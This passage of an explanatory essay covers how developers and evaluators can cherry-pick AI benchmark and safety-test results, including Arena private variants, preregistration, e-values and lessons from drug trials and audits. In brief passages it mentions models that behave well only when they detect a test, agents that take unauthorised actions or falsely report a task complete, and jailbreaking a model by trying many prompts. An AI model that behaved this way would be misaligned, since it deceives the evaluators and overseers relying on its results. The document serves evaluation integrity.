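The winner may also be better only at pleasing Arena's visitors. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model with different amounts of Arena data. As the share of Arena data rose from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate against a fixed rival rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions taken from the site. Its score on a test of general knowledge fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Training on material similar to the test is a different practice from selective disclosure, but private variants make such training easier because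 each one collects more of the visitors' requests. When Cohere increased its variants from one to three, its share of the requests rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

Unequal access to testing can also distort comparisons between developers. If one developer can choose the best of 50 variants and its rival submits only one, the first may rank higher even though its models are worse on average. The ranking could be correct for the two released models but still mislead anyone who uses it to judge which company builds better models.

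### The organisers' reply and the rules in 2026

Singh and colleagues proposed five reforms:

1. Publish the scores of all submitted variants permanently.
2. Limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time.
3. Retire commercial and open models at equal rates.
4. Choose models for battles by how uncertain their scores are.
5. List every retired model. (They counted 205 models that had almost stopped appearing, against 47 on the official list.)

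LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* denies any favouritism. It says that LMArena's policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for. LMArena had already helped Cohere test nine unreleased models that year. The response also objects that the variance behind the 100-point figure was arbitrary, and puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The bell-curve arithmetic gives about 14 points for identical models, so the two sides differ little on how much luck can raise a score. They disagree mainly over whether finding a better variant counts as a distortion, and LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

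The scores of the two identical copies had overlapping error bars, as the reply also points out, but a developer free to publish either score would choose the higher one, 1069.

LMArena, since renamed Arena, promised to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in if the developer had tested more than ten variants at once. The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), last updated in April, drop the ten-variant threshold. Any model that Arena tested anonymously before its release now gets a preliminary score until "enough" new votes arrive. A developer that lists a model shortly before its public release must confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical, which addresses the problem with Llama 4. Arena also publishes a list of retired models, as Singh and colleagues had asked.

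Developers can still test as many private variants as Arena has room for, see the results privately and withdraw a variant early. A later version of the rules, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps this arrangement. Nobody can stop a test of a model that is already public, so developers can disclose results selectively only before release. Readers still don't learn how many other variants a developer tested before choosing the best one.

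New votes remove the luck only if they replace the old ones. If Arena added 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones, 60% of the lucky gain would remain. Arena doesn't say in the rules which method it uses, but it can discard old votes. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), in July it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from that month.

Arena also now earns its money from the companies it ranks. Since September 2025, it has sold AI developers and other businesses detailed results from visitors' votes. LMArena (2026) announced in January that it had raised $150 million, and named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar* (2026) reports that annualised revenue reached $100 million in June, up from $30 million in December. In October, Arena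 raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*.

When LMArena launched the service, it promised to evaluate all public models by the same method, regardless of commercial interest. Nothing in the public record suggests that it has broken that promise. But publishing every private score, the first and most important of the five reforms, would probably make the service less attractive to the developers that pay for it, so LMArena has a financial reason not to do so.

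### Repeating a safety test

On a safety test, a developer usually wants a low score for dangerous ability, and a critic may want a high one. Either can run the test many times and report only the most favorable score. In the earlier example, a score below 20% counts as safe. Suppose each side runs ten tests, each with 100 new tasks. A dangerous model with a true success rate of 25% will get a lowest score of about 18%, so its developer can usually find a passing result. A harmless model with a true rate of 15% will get a highest score of about 21%, so a critic can often find a failing one. With 400 tasks per test, the dangerous model's lowest score would be about 22% and the harmless model's highest about 18%, so usually neither side would find the result it wanted.

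The developer has more room to choose, because it can test versions that nobody else has seen. It might train 20 variants and release the one with the best safety score. That variant's higher score would be partly luck, and could partly reflect better behaviour. It could also come from being especially good at spotting tests and behaving well in them.

Critics have an advantage of their own, because one example is enough to show that a model's safeguards can fail. If a researcher tries 1,000 prompts and one of them gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, the researcher has shown this even if the model refused the other 999. The researcher needs to disclose the other attempts only when making a claim about how often the safeguards fail. A developer that says its model is safe enough is making a claim about all the prompts users might try, so one good result among many proves much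 less.

Reporting the best result is also less misleading when the tester says how it was chosen. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that the score it reported for Mythos Preview on its automated weapons tests was the highest among several versions of the model.

There are very few documented cases of developers repeating a safety test until the model passed. It's hard to infer from this whether or how often developers do it, because a developer that hid its failed tests would leave outsiders little to find. The strongest evidence of hidden testing concerns Chatbot Arena, which at the time ranked models by how much people liked their answers rather than by safety.

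In October 2026 Arena launched an Alignment Index, which ranks AI agents on failures such as taking unauthorised actions and falsely reporting that a task is complete. Several OpenAI models led the preliminary ranking, and UA.News reports that Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth. If developers can see private scores for unreleased variants, they will be able to choose which safety scores to publish, as they once did with popularity scores.

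### Do the other tests matter?

Some philosophers of statistics think worries about repeated testing are exaggerated. Rubin (2024), in *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated*, argues that running other tests doesn't change the rate of false positives (Type I errors) for any single test. He imagines a researcher who compares men's and women's attitudes to 20 subjects, including the death penalty and pizza. If the researcher makes a separate claim about each subject, the test on pizza has a 5% false positive rate whatever happens in the other 19.

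Rubin accepts that the false positive rate rises when several tests bear on one claim. If a researcher will reject a hypothesis if any of three tests is significant, each with a 5% threshold, the false positive rate for that decision is 14.3%. But he thinks this increase is easy to notice and correct, and he doesn't defend hiding relevant results. He also distinguishes a test's false positive rate from the chance that a particular positive result is false, which he says scientists can't calculate.

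Suppose a dangerous model has a 5% chance of passing a safety test, and its developer runs ten such tests with new tasks each time. The model's chance of passing the tenth is still 5%, however the first nine went. But readers of the developer's announcement see the tenth test because the model passed it, not because they chose it in advance. If the developer would have announced a pass on any of the ten, a dangerous model will produce an announcement about 40% of the time, the same as if ten separate teams had each tested it once.

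On Rubin's own account, the relevant error rate for the announcement is 40%, because the developer would have offered a pass on any of the ten tests as evidence that the model is safe enough, as in his case of three tests and one hypothesis. Rubin could answer that the announcement claims only that the model passed the tenth test, and that the rate for that claim is still 5%. But few readers care about the tenth test except as evidence of whether the model is safe enough.

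Rubin also claims that such inflation is easy to notice, because readers can work out the error rate from the conclusions a researcher reports, without knowing what the researcher planned. This works when the researcher reports every test. A reader who sees one pass and doesn't know about nine unreported failures can't tell that there is anything to correct. The public learned about Meta's 27 variants on Chatbot Arena only because a competitor's researchers spent three months asking anonymous chatbots who had made them.

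## Making repeated testing costly or visible

A developer can keep testing until something passes because each extra attempt costs little and nobody sees the failures. Evaluators and regulators can try to make attempts more expensive or failures visible. The theory behind making attempts more expensive comes largely from drug approval, where a company weighs the price of a trial against the profit it would make if the drug passed.

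### When a bad product is worth testing

If a test costs C and passing it is worth R to the company, even a product without merit is worth submitting when its chance of passing is greater than C/R. With a $20,000 test and a $10 million reward, the break-even chance is 0.2%. If a dangerous model has a 5% chance of passing a safety test, its developer needs 20 attempts on average, which cost $400,000 and leave a profit of $9.6 million.

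Regulators can use the same ratio to deter companies from submitting bad products, as Tetenov showed in *An economic theory of statistical testing* (2016). A company that knows its drug is useless will lose money on average by applying if the drug's chance of approval is below C/R. Tetenov puts the ratio at about 15% for an average Phase III trial, the large trial that usually comes last before approval.

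*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which approval becomes weaker evidence that a drug works when the reward for approval is larger. A trial costs $10 million and approves 5% of useless drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a useless drug would lose $5 million on average by running the trial, so it doesn't run one, and every approved drug works. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company gains $40 million on average. With 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs would then be useless. Approving only 0.5% of useless drugs would make their trials unprofitable again.

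AI tests are cheap compared with what a good result can earn, so this rule requires very strict thresholds. In the earlier example, the dangerous model succeeds at 25% of dangerous tasks and the harmless model at 15%. To keep the dangerous model's chance of passing a 100-task test below 0.2%, the evaluator could allow at most 12 successes, and the harmless model would then pass only about a quarter of the time. With 400 tasks, the evaluator could allow 75 successes and stay below the same 0.2% limit, while the harmless model would pass about 98% of the time.

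Companies can also choose how large a trial to run. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) finds that a company whose product is worse than the existing ones will always pick the smallest trial the regulator allows, because extra data costs money and makes a lucky pass less likely. A regulator therefore needs a minimum sample size as well as a threshold. The paper also finds that looser thresholds attract weaker products, while strict ones can keep out good products with small markets, such as drugs for rare diseases. In AI, a university laboratory that would gain $100,000 by passing a $20,000 test breaks even if it has a 20% chance of passing. A threshold designed for a $10 million reward would be a hundred times stricter than necessary for the laboratory.

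All this assumes that companies care only about average profit. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (Shi, Bates and Wainwright, 2024) extends the theory to cautious companies and uncertain rewards. It also shows that regulators can learn something from a company's willingness to pay for a test. In the $100 million example, a company that cares only about average profit will pay for the trial only if it thinks its drug is at least 7% likely to work. In the $1 billion example, even a company that is sure its drug is useless will pay, so the regulator learns nothing. Cheap AI tests with large rewards resemble the second case.

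### How strict each of several tests should be

The usual remedy for multiple testing is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. If an evaluator wants at most a 5% chance of any false positive across 20 tests, each test gets a threshold of 0.25%. This works even when the tests' errors are related, but it reduces power. With ten tests, the threshold drops to 0.5%, and a test that had 80% power at the 5% threshold has only about 46%. Getting back to 80% would require nearly twice as many tasks.

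In *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, which they revised in February 2026, Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus (2021) ask when this correction makes economic sense. Their researcher tests several treatments in one experiment and earns a reward for each one that passes. To discourage researchers from testing treatments they know to be useless, the regulator should set the false positive rate for each test at:

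C / (b|J|)

C is the cost of the whole experiment, b is the reward per success and |J| is the number of hypotheses. If every treatment is useless and each passes with probability α, the researcher expects to earn αb|J|. The formula gives the α at which these expected earnings equal C.

If an experiment costs the same however many hypotheses it tests, doubling the number of hypotheses halves the allowed false-positive rate for each one, which is the full Bonferroni correction. If the cost rises in proportion to the number of hypotheses, no correction is necessary, because the researcher already pays for every extra chance of a lucky result.

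Drug trials fall in between. Viviano and colleagues use an estimate that fixed costs make up 46% of the average cost of a Phase III trial, and assume that a typical trial looks at three groups of patients. Starting from 5% for a single test, they get these thresholds:

| Number of tests | Cost-based threshold | Bonferroni threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 1.7% |
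| No limit | 1.4% | 0% |

The threshold for a single test matters more than the correction for multiple tests. American guidelines recommend 2.5% for a single one-sided test, and Tetenov's estimate is six times that. Larger samples also justify looser thresholds, because they cost the company more. Viviano and colleagues found a different cost pattern in about 700 proposals for field experiments in development economics. Doubling the number of treatments was associated with a cost increase of only about 10–17%, so the resulting thresholds were close to Bonferroni's.

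Automated AI evaluations probably resemble those field experiments more than drug trials. Suppose an evaluator spends $15,000 adapting its software to a model, after which each test costs $300. For ten tests, the formula gives a significance threshold of 0.59% per test, barely above Bonferroni's 0.5%. Tests that each need new human experts would justify a much smaller correction.

The formula also assumes that each success earns its own reward, as when a company gets separate approvals for separate groups of patients. That assumption fails for a developer that needs only one pass out of ten to call its model safe. When one success is enough, Viviano and colleagues limit the chance that at least one useless treatment passes, rather than the false-positive rate for each test.

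A more serious limit for AI is that the model assumes the researcher declares every test in advance, and it explicitly leaves out selective reporting. Viviano and colleagues consider this reasonable for drugs, because American law requires companies to register most trials. They still worry that a company could present one experiment as several to get looser thresholds. An AI developer would more likely run 27 tests and declare one, and no formula based on the number of declared tests can correct for that.

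### Registering a test before running it

Researchers preregister a study by publicly committing to their hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data. For an AI evaluation, they would specify the exact model version, prompts, tools, grader, number of attempts and passing score. A tester who could report any of 24 scores would have to choose which one to report before seeing any of them.

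*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much freedom testers have without such a plan. Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate towards a number seen earlier. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other settings, the results ranged from strong anchoring to strong effects in the opposite direction. A researcher could truthfully report consistent anchoring in three models from different companies by selecting those results from a much larger set, most of which showed something different.

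Vaccaro quotes an earlier paper by Horton and colleagues, who doubt that preregistration has much benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. She answers that cheap experiments need it more, because cost no longer discourages researchers from trying everything. She is right that they need it more, but low cost also makes preregistration easier to evade. An AI developer can run the whole test on Monday, choose the prompt that passed, register it on Tuesday and run the test again on Wednesday as if for the first time. A drug company can't do this because it can't know a trial's results before it recruits patients.

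Vaccaro's template therefore asks researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. They can still lie, but making a false statement on a dated public record is riskier than not disclosing the number.

Another solution is to register the test before the model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers who use language models to classify data register their procedure, then run it on the next suitable model released by any of several companies. Thomas and colleagues tried this with 20 models and 11 combinations of prompts and settings on two tasks where they knew the true answer. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, were written by AI. In the other, models judged which of two days' food diaries had fewer calories, where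 calories did not really differ on average between the first and second days.

Settings that produced a false effect on one model failed to produce it on the next in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. In a run that Thomas and colleagues preregistered, they failed in six of seven cases. Even when Thomas and colleagues assumed a researcher would choose the most promising setting, the protocol blocked at least 60% of the false effects. The average wait for a new model was about two weeks.

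The diary result is less impressive than it looks. Thomas and colleagues counted a false effect whenever a model picked the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs. A model guessing at random would do that about 31% of the time, so a setting that produced the effect by luck would fail on the next model about 69% of the time, close to the 73% they found. Running the same model again on new diaries might have worked nearly as well as testing another model.

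A regulator that wants to know whether the current model is safe can apply the same principle without waiting for the next one. It can have the developer submit a final version of the model first, then draw the questions.

Rubin, who thinks worries about multiple testing are exaggerated, is also sceptical of preregistration. In *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?* (Rubin, 2020), he argues that readers need to know whether a method is sound and gain little from knowing what the researcher originally planned. If researchers explain their choices, publish their data and materials, and show how other reasonable choices would change the result, readers can judge the method for themselves. This argument works well for open benchmarks but poorly for tests of weapons knowledge, which evaluators can't safely publish, and for unreleased models, which nobody else can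 run. Vaccaro adds that published code lets others repeat the final analysis but doesn't reveal earlier versions.

Several recent standards, all voluntary, ask AI evaluators to register their plans. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, requires a report to state which results would have changed its conclusion, which is the information thezvi wanted from Anthropic. For full credit, the report must also say whether the developer had registered its interpretation beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party. The reporting checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a publicly verifiable plan dated before the evaluation was complete. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for planning and registering AI evaluations, ends with a report that explains any departures from the plan. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues do not require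 preregistration, and Vaccaro was still urging them to adopt it in 2026.

### What happened when drug trials went public

Medicine has much more experience with registration. The US government opened its public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, and it now has more than half a million entries. US law has required most drug trials to be registered since 2007. A company must state the treatment, the main outcomes, the planned number of patients and the study design.

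Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, compared 55 large heart and lung trials funded by the American government. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published later. Registration probably explains part of the drop, because it stopped researchers from choosing the main outcome after seeing the data. But ordinary treatment also improved over the period, which makes it harder for a new drug to show a benefit, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the two effects.

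A register also lets outsiders count the missing results. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared journal articles with the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) files on 74 trials. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and companies published 37 of those. Of the other 36, companies left 22 unpublished and presented 11 as positive. As a result, 94% of the trials in the journals appeared positive, while the FDA considered only 51% of all the trials positive.

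Companies and universities can also register a trial and then fail to report its results. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials that US law required to report results on the register within a year of finishing. Only 41% did so on time, and 64% had reported when the study was done. Registration at least makes missing results visible, and regulators can pursue them.

### Publishing every run

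Publishing all attempts at an AI test would let readers pool the results, so a developer couldn't pass off one lucky score as typical. If a public failure would also cost the developer F in lost sales and reputation, the break-even chance of passing rises from C/R to (C + F)/(R + F). For the $20,000 test with a $10 million reward, a public failure that cost $1 million would raise the break-even chance from 0.2% to 9.3%, so a dangerous model with a 5% chance of passing would no longer be worth submitting. No evaluator could charge a testing fee large enough to have the same effect.

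This also gives developers a reason to avoid tests whose results will become public, including tests that would have been useful to them, and they can still practise in private. A company can hardly hide a drug trial, which involves hospitals, ethics committees and hundreds of patients, but a benchmark run may involve only one engineer and a rented server. A rule that developers must publish every run is therefore hard to enforce on their own computers, where they can call almost anything "development". It's much easier to enforce on an evaluator's platform, which keeps its own records. The main reform that Singh and colleagues proposed for Chatbot Arena was a platform rule of this kind.

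### Limiting attempts and hiding the questions

An evaluator that controls access to a test can also limit the number of attempts. The dangerous model from the earlier example has a 10% chance of passing a 100-task test. With three attempts on new tasks, its chance of passing at least once rises to 27%, and with ten, to 65%. A limit of one attempt is best for a final safety decision, although developers will reasonably want another if the software crashes or they have fixed a real fault. The evaluator can allow that and publish both results.

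Developers can get around a limit on test submissions by using several accounts or by entering slightly different models. In 2015 the organisers of ImageNet, an image-recognition competition, found that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 entries in about six months, despite a limit of two a week. The organisers barred the team for a year. They could detect the extra entries because every entry passed through their server.

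A private test set, meaning questions that the evaluator keeps secret, stops developers from training on the answers or adjusting prompts to suit those questions. But developers can still choose the luckiest of many scores, so the evaluator also needs to limit attempts. Every score the evaluator returns also reveals a little about the hidden questions. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) suggests that a leaderboard should update a competitor's score only when the new one beats their previous best by a clear margin, so that competitors can't learn from tiny changes.

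The questions may not stay private for long. An evaluator that tests a model over the internet sends its questions to the developer's computers, where staff could save them. A contract can forbid this, but the evaluator will struggle to check that the developer complies. If the evaluator runs the model on its own machines instead, the developer must hand over the model itself, which is its most valuable property.

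Using each question only once is safer but more expensive. At $100 per question, 400 new questions would add $40,000 to the cost of every test. This burdens honest developers, but it also raises C, which discourages repeated attempts.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the test for wrong answers or unfair questions. An evaluator can reduce this problem by letting a trusted third party inspect the questions. It can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of them, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. The evaluator can later use the fingerprint to prove that it didn't swap the questions after seeing the scores, although this doesn't prove that the questions were good.

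### Evidence that allows for more testing

Evaluators sometimes have good reasons to keep testing, such as when the first hundred tasks leave the answer unclear. E-values let them do so without the extra false positives that come from repeatedly checking an ordinary significance test. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) defines an e-value as a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the claim is false.

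One way to understand an e-value is as the winnings from a bet. Suppose an evaluator wants to support the claim that a model succeeds at fewer than 25% of dangerous tasks, and suspects that the true rate is 15%. The evaluator starts with $1 and bets it all on each task. When the model succeeds, the evaluator multiplies the money by 0.15/0.25, or 0.6. When the model fails, the evaluator multiplies it by 0.85/0.75, or about 1.13. If the model's true rate is 25%, the average multiplier is exactly 1:

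0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 1.13 ≈ 1

If the rate is higher than 25%, the evaluator loses money on average, so a large sum is evidence that the model is safer than that.

If the claim is false, the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the betting goes on. The evaluator can therefore check the total after every task and stop at $20 while keeping the false positive rate at or below 5%. A harmless model with a true rate of 15% would take about 100 tasks on average to reach $20. It would take about 210 tasks to reach $500, a total that a dangerous model reaches at most 0.2% of the time.

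Bates and colleagues showed that a regulator can deter companies from submitting useless products by making rewards proportional to an e-value, with the cost of the trial as the stake. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, October 2026) extended this to companies that may stop an experiment whenever they like. A company pays once to enter and can then collect data without further charges, which suits AI tests that are expensive to set up but cheap to continue.

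Chugg and colleagues also let the regulator pay in stages. The regulator divides each payment by the amount of evidence required for it, and the sum of the results must not exceed the entry cost. With a $20,000 entry cost, the regulator could offer $10 million for evidence of 500, because $10 million divided by 500 is $20,000. It could instead offer $2 million for evidence of 200 and another $5 million for 500, because each of those comes to $10,000. Either way, a company with a useless product can't profit on average, no matter when it stops testing. In practice, customers and investors provide most of the reward for a good AI evaluation, and they don't follow a payment schedule. But an evaluator could still refuse to certify a model until the evidence reached 500.

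E-values don't correct for bias. If clumsy prompts make a dangerous model succeed at 15% of tasks instead of 25%, the e-value for safety will reach 500 as quickly as it would for a harmless model.

They also fail if a developer can abandon one sequence of tests and secretly start another. An evaluator who knows about all the sequences can average their e-values, and the result is still a valid e-value. If one of ten sequences ended at 20 and the other nine near zero, the average would be about 2, which is weak evidence. But this requires a complete record of the attempts, which the developer has little reason to keep.

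## What other industries show about who pays the evaluator

Someone outside the developer has to run the tests or keep the record of attempts, and that work needs funding. Whoever pays an evaluator often holds three other powers as well: choosing the evaluator, controlling what it can examine, and deciding whether to publish the result. People who argue about an evaluator's independence usually ask only who pays it, but when one company holds all four powers, it is hard to tell which does the most harm. Drug trials, pollution audits and credit ratings divide these powers in different ways, and researchers have studied all three for much longer than AI evaluation.

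### Four powers that can bias honest work

Payment can influence which results an evaluator double-checks. An evaluator that hopes for another contract may look harder for mistakes in results the client will dislike than in results the client will like. Even if every correction it makes is right, most of the remaining mistakes will then favour the client. A payer can also offer too little, so that the evaluator runs 20 tasks when it needed 200.

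Funders can influence results by choosing the evaluators, even when those evaluators don't care about money. The makers of the heart drugs, for instance, funded researchers who already preferred to measure heartbeats.

A developer that controls access to its model limits what an honest evaluator can find. If it lets outside evaluators test only the version customers use, which refuses most dangerous requests, the evaluators will truthfully report finding little dangerous ability.

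A company that controls publication can leave the evaluator alone completely and rely on selective disclosure, releasing only the honest reports that it likes.

### The same drugs under different sponsors

Most reports of drug trials name their funders, so researchers can compare company-funded trials with the rest. Lundh and colleagues summarised these comparisons in a review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. The 2012 edition combined 48 studies and found that company-funded research was 1.32 times as likely as independent research to report a positive outcome (95% interval 1.21 to 1.44), according to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*. If half of the independent trials were positive, about two-thirds of the company-funded ones would be. The 2017 edition covered 75 studies and more than 8,000 trials, and *Epistemic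 Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes its results as the same as or similar to those of earlier reviews.

In the 2012 edition, the company-funded studies looked no worse on the usual measures of quality, such as risk of bias. One possible explanation for the gap was that the studies' conclusions went further than their data justified, which a regulator who checked only the methods would have missed.

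The pattern is weaker in surgery. Of 11 studies of sponsorship in surgical research, five linked sponsorship to positive results. Only two of the 11 had searched for trials systematically, and neither found a link.

A consistent gap could appear even if sponsors didn't change results, because companies might mostly fund trials of drugs they have good reason to believe in, or test their drugs against weak competitors. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, found that they do both, and avoided the problem by comparing trials that tested exactly the same sets of drugs but had different sponsors. The trials covered 21 antidepressants and 14 antipsychotics. All of them assigned patients at random and were double-blind, meaning that neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which drug.

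Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, paid for 14 trials comparing it with Prozac, a rival's drug. Effexor did better in 12 of those trials, but in only one of the three trials that had other funding. This difference proves little by itself, because if funding had no effect, chance would still produce a split at least this favourable to Wyeth about one time in eight.

Across the whole data set, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its own maker or marketer sponsored the trial. Its probability of coming out as the best drug in the trial also rose by 28 percentage points, from a base of 39%. The result persisted when Oostrom looked only at trials run after the drug's approval, which makes early enthusiasm a less likely explanation.

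Oostrom then looked for the cause. The sponsored trials were similar to the others in length, dose, number of patients, and the patients' age, sex and severity of illness. Adjusting for these barely changed the effect. Adding unpublished trials shrank it, and publication bias could explain most of it. The companies had mostly run fair trials and then published the ones that went well, as Turner and colleagues' comparison with the FDA's files also suggests.

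From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish trials that researchers hadn't registered in advance, and the sponsorship effect shrank. The effect was also smaller among trials in the public register than among unregistered ones. Other rules and habits changed in the same years, so registration may not explain the whole decline.

This is limited evidence about payment, because Oostrom counted a drug as sponsored if its maker paid for the trial, but also if an author worked for the company or declared a tie to it. Sponsors also weren't assigned at random, and companies may have designed their trials differently in ways the data don't record. Still, if most of the bias came from selective publication, an AI developer that pays an outside evaluator but can't block its report lacks the power that mattered most in these trials.

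### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on choosing and paying evaluators comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which measures pollution from their pipes and chimneys three times a year. The factories used to hire and pay the auditors.

The rules included sensible safeguards. Audit teams needed qualifications and a new certificate every two years, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But auditors and factories told researchers that a report could cost as little as $200–300. Factories reported paying about $480 on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about $800, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

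Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement. They took all 473 eligible factories around two large cities and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool of money that the researchers had raised.
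3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

Late in the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to factories under the old rules. For particulates, an air pollutant, the auditors there had reported 7% of factories over the legal limit, while the engineers found 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Across all the pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the limit.

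The new rules cut these false passes by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some misreporting continued, since auditors under the new rules still reported suspiciously many particulate readings just below the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the new rules, when the factory no longer chose and paid them. The new rules therefore changed how firms reported, rather than only attracting more honest firms.

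About six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This pattern fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, mostly for factories far over the limit. A few extremely dirty factories under the old rules raise the estimate, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when Duflo and colleagues cap the highest readings.

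The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory under the new rules got all four. Duflo and colleagues doubt that some of them would work alone. If factories could still choose their auditors, they could look for a lenient one even if a central pool paid the fee, and auditors would still gain from a reputation for leniency despite the spot checks. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking any measurements. And without spot checks, auditors could accept a higher fee and work just as they did before.

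Two comparisons give limited evidence about the separate parts of the new rules. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution at factories under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others. Auditors also reported more accurately at factories under the old rules if they had recently had a spot check at one. Neither comparison was random, so both are weaker evidence than the main result.

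Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the package cost $1,300 per factory and produced $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water. But the experiment lasted two years, which may have been too short for factories and auditors to find ways around the rules, such as befriending the engineers who did the spot checks. The researchers also funded the pool, so the experiment didn't test how well the system would work if the factories had to fund it.

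### Credit ratings and evaluator shopping

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, from AAA down to D. Rating agencies once charged the investors who used the ratings. In the early 1970s, around the time cheap photocopying let investors share ratings for free, the agencies switched to charging the issuers, the companies that sell the bonds. Issuers want high ratings because they lower borrowing costs.

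An issuer that can choose its agency can pick the one most likely to give the desired result, a practice called evaluator shopping. This can raise the published rating even if every agency is honest, just as reporting only the best of several benchmark runs can raise a model's score. If three agencies rate a bond correctly on average, but with random errors that have a standard deviation of one notch (one step on the scale, such as from A− to A), an issuer that publishes only the best rating will gain about 0.85 of a notch on average. The issuer gains more if some agencies are known to be lenient, because it can go straight to them.

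*Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* finds evidence that issuers do so in the American corporate bond market. Agencies that tended to favour a particular company were more likely to rate its new bonds, especially when a bond had only one rating. Issuers often delayed a less favourable rating until after selling the bond. Bonds with flattering ratings were more likely to default. Investors allowed for the bias, which limits the damage to them, but many rules for banks and insurers rely on the published grade.

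Competition can also lower standards at agencies that issuers can't avoid. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the credit rating business for most of its history. Then Fitch's share of ratings in the typical industry grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Many politicians and investors had hoped that more competition would improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, tested this by comparing industries where Fitch's share grew quickly with those where it grew slowly.

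They found Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings where Fitch gained more of the market. A typical increase in Fitch's share was associated with a one-notch upgrade for between one in nine and one in five companies, depending on the statistical controls. Ratings also predicted defaults less well. In one version of the analysis, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe, compared with 2.2 times when Fitch's share was high.

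Becker and Milbourn think this happened because competition made a good reputation less valuable. An agency that expects large profits for decades has a strong reason to protect its reputation, and a rival that takes some of those profits weakens that reason. They don't blame shopping, because Moody's and S&P rate practically every public American corporate bond, whether or not the issuer pays. Issuers therefore couldn't suppress an unwelcome rating, though the evidence on shopping suggests they could still delay it.

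Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, used the same measure of competition but corrected differently for hidden differences between industries, and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. This casts doubt on the claim that ratings rose with competition, but it is weaker evidence on whether they became worse at predicting default.

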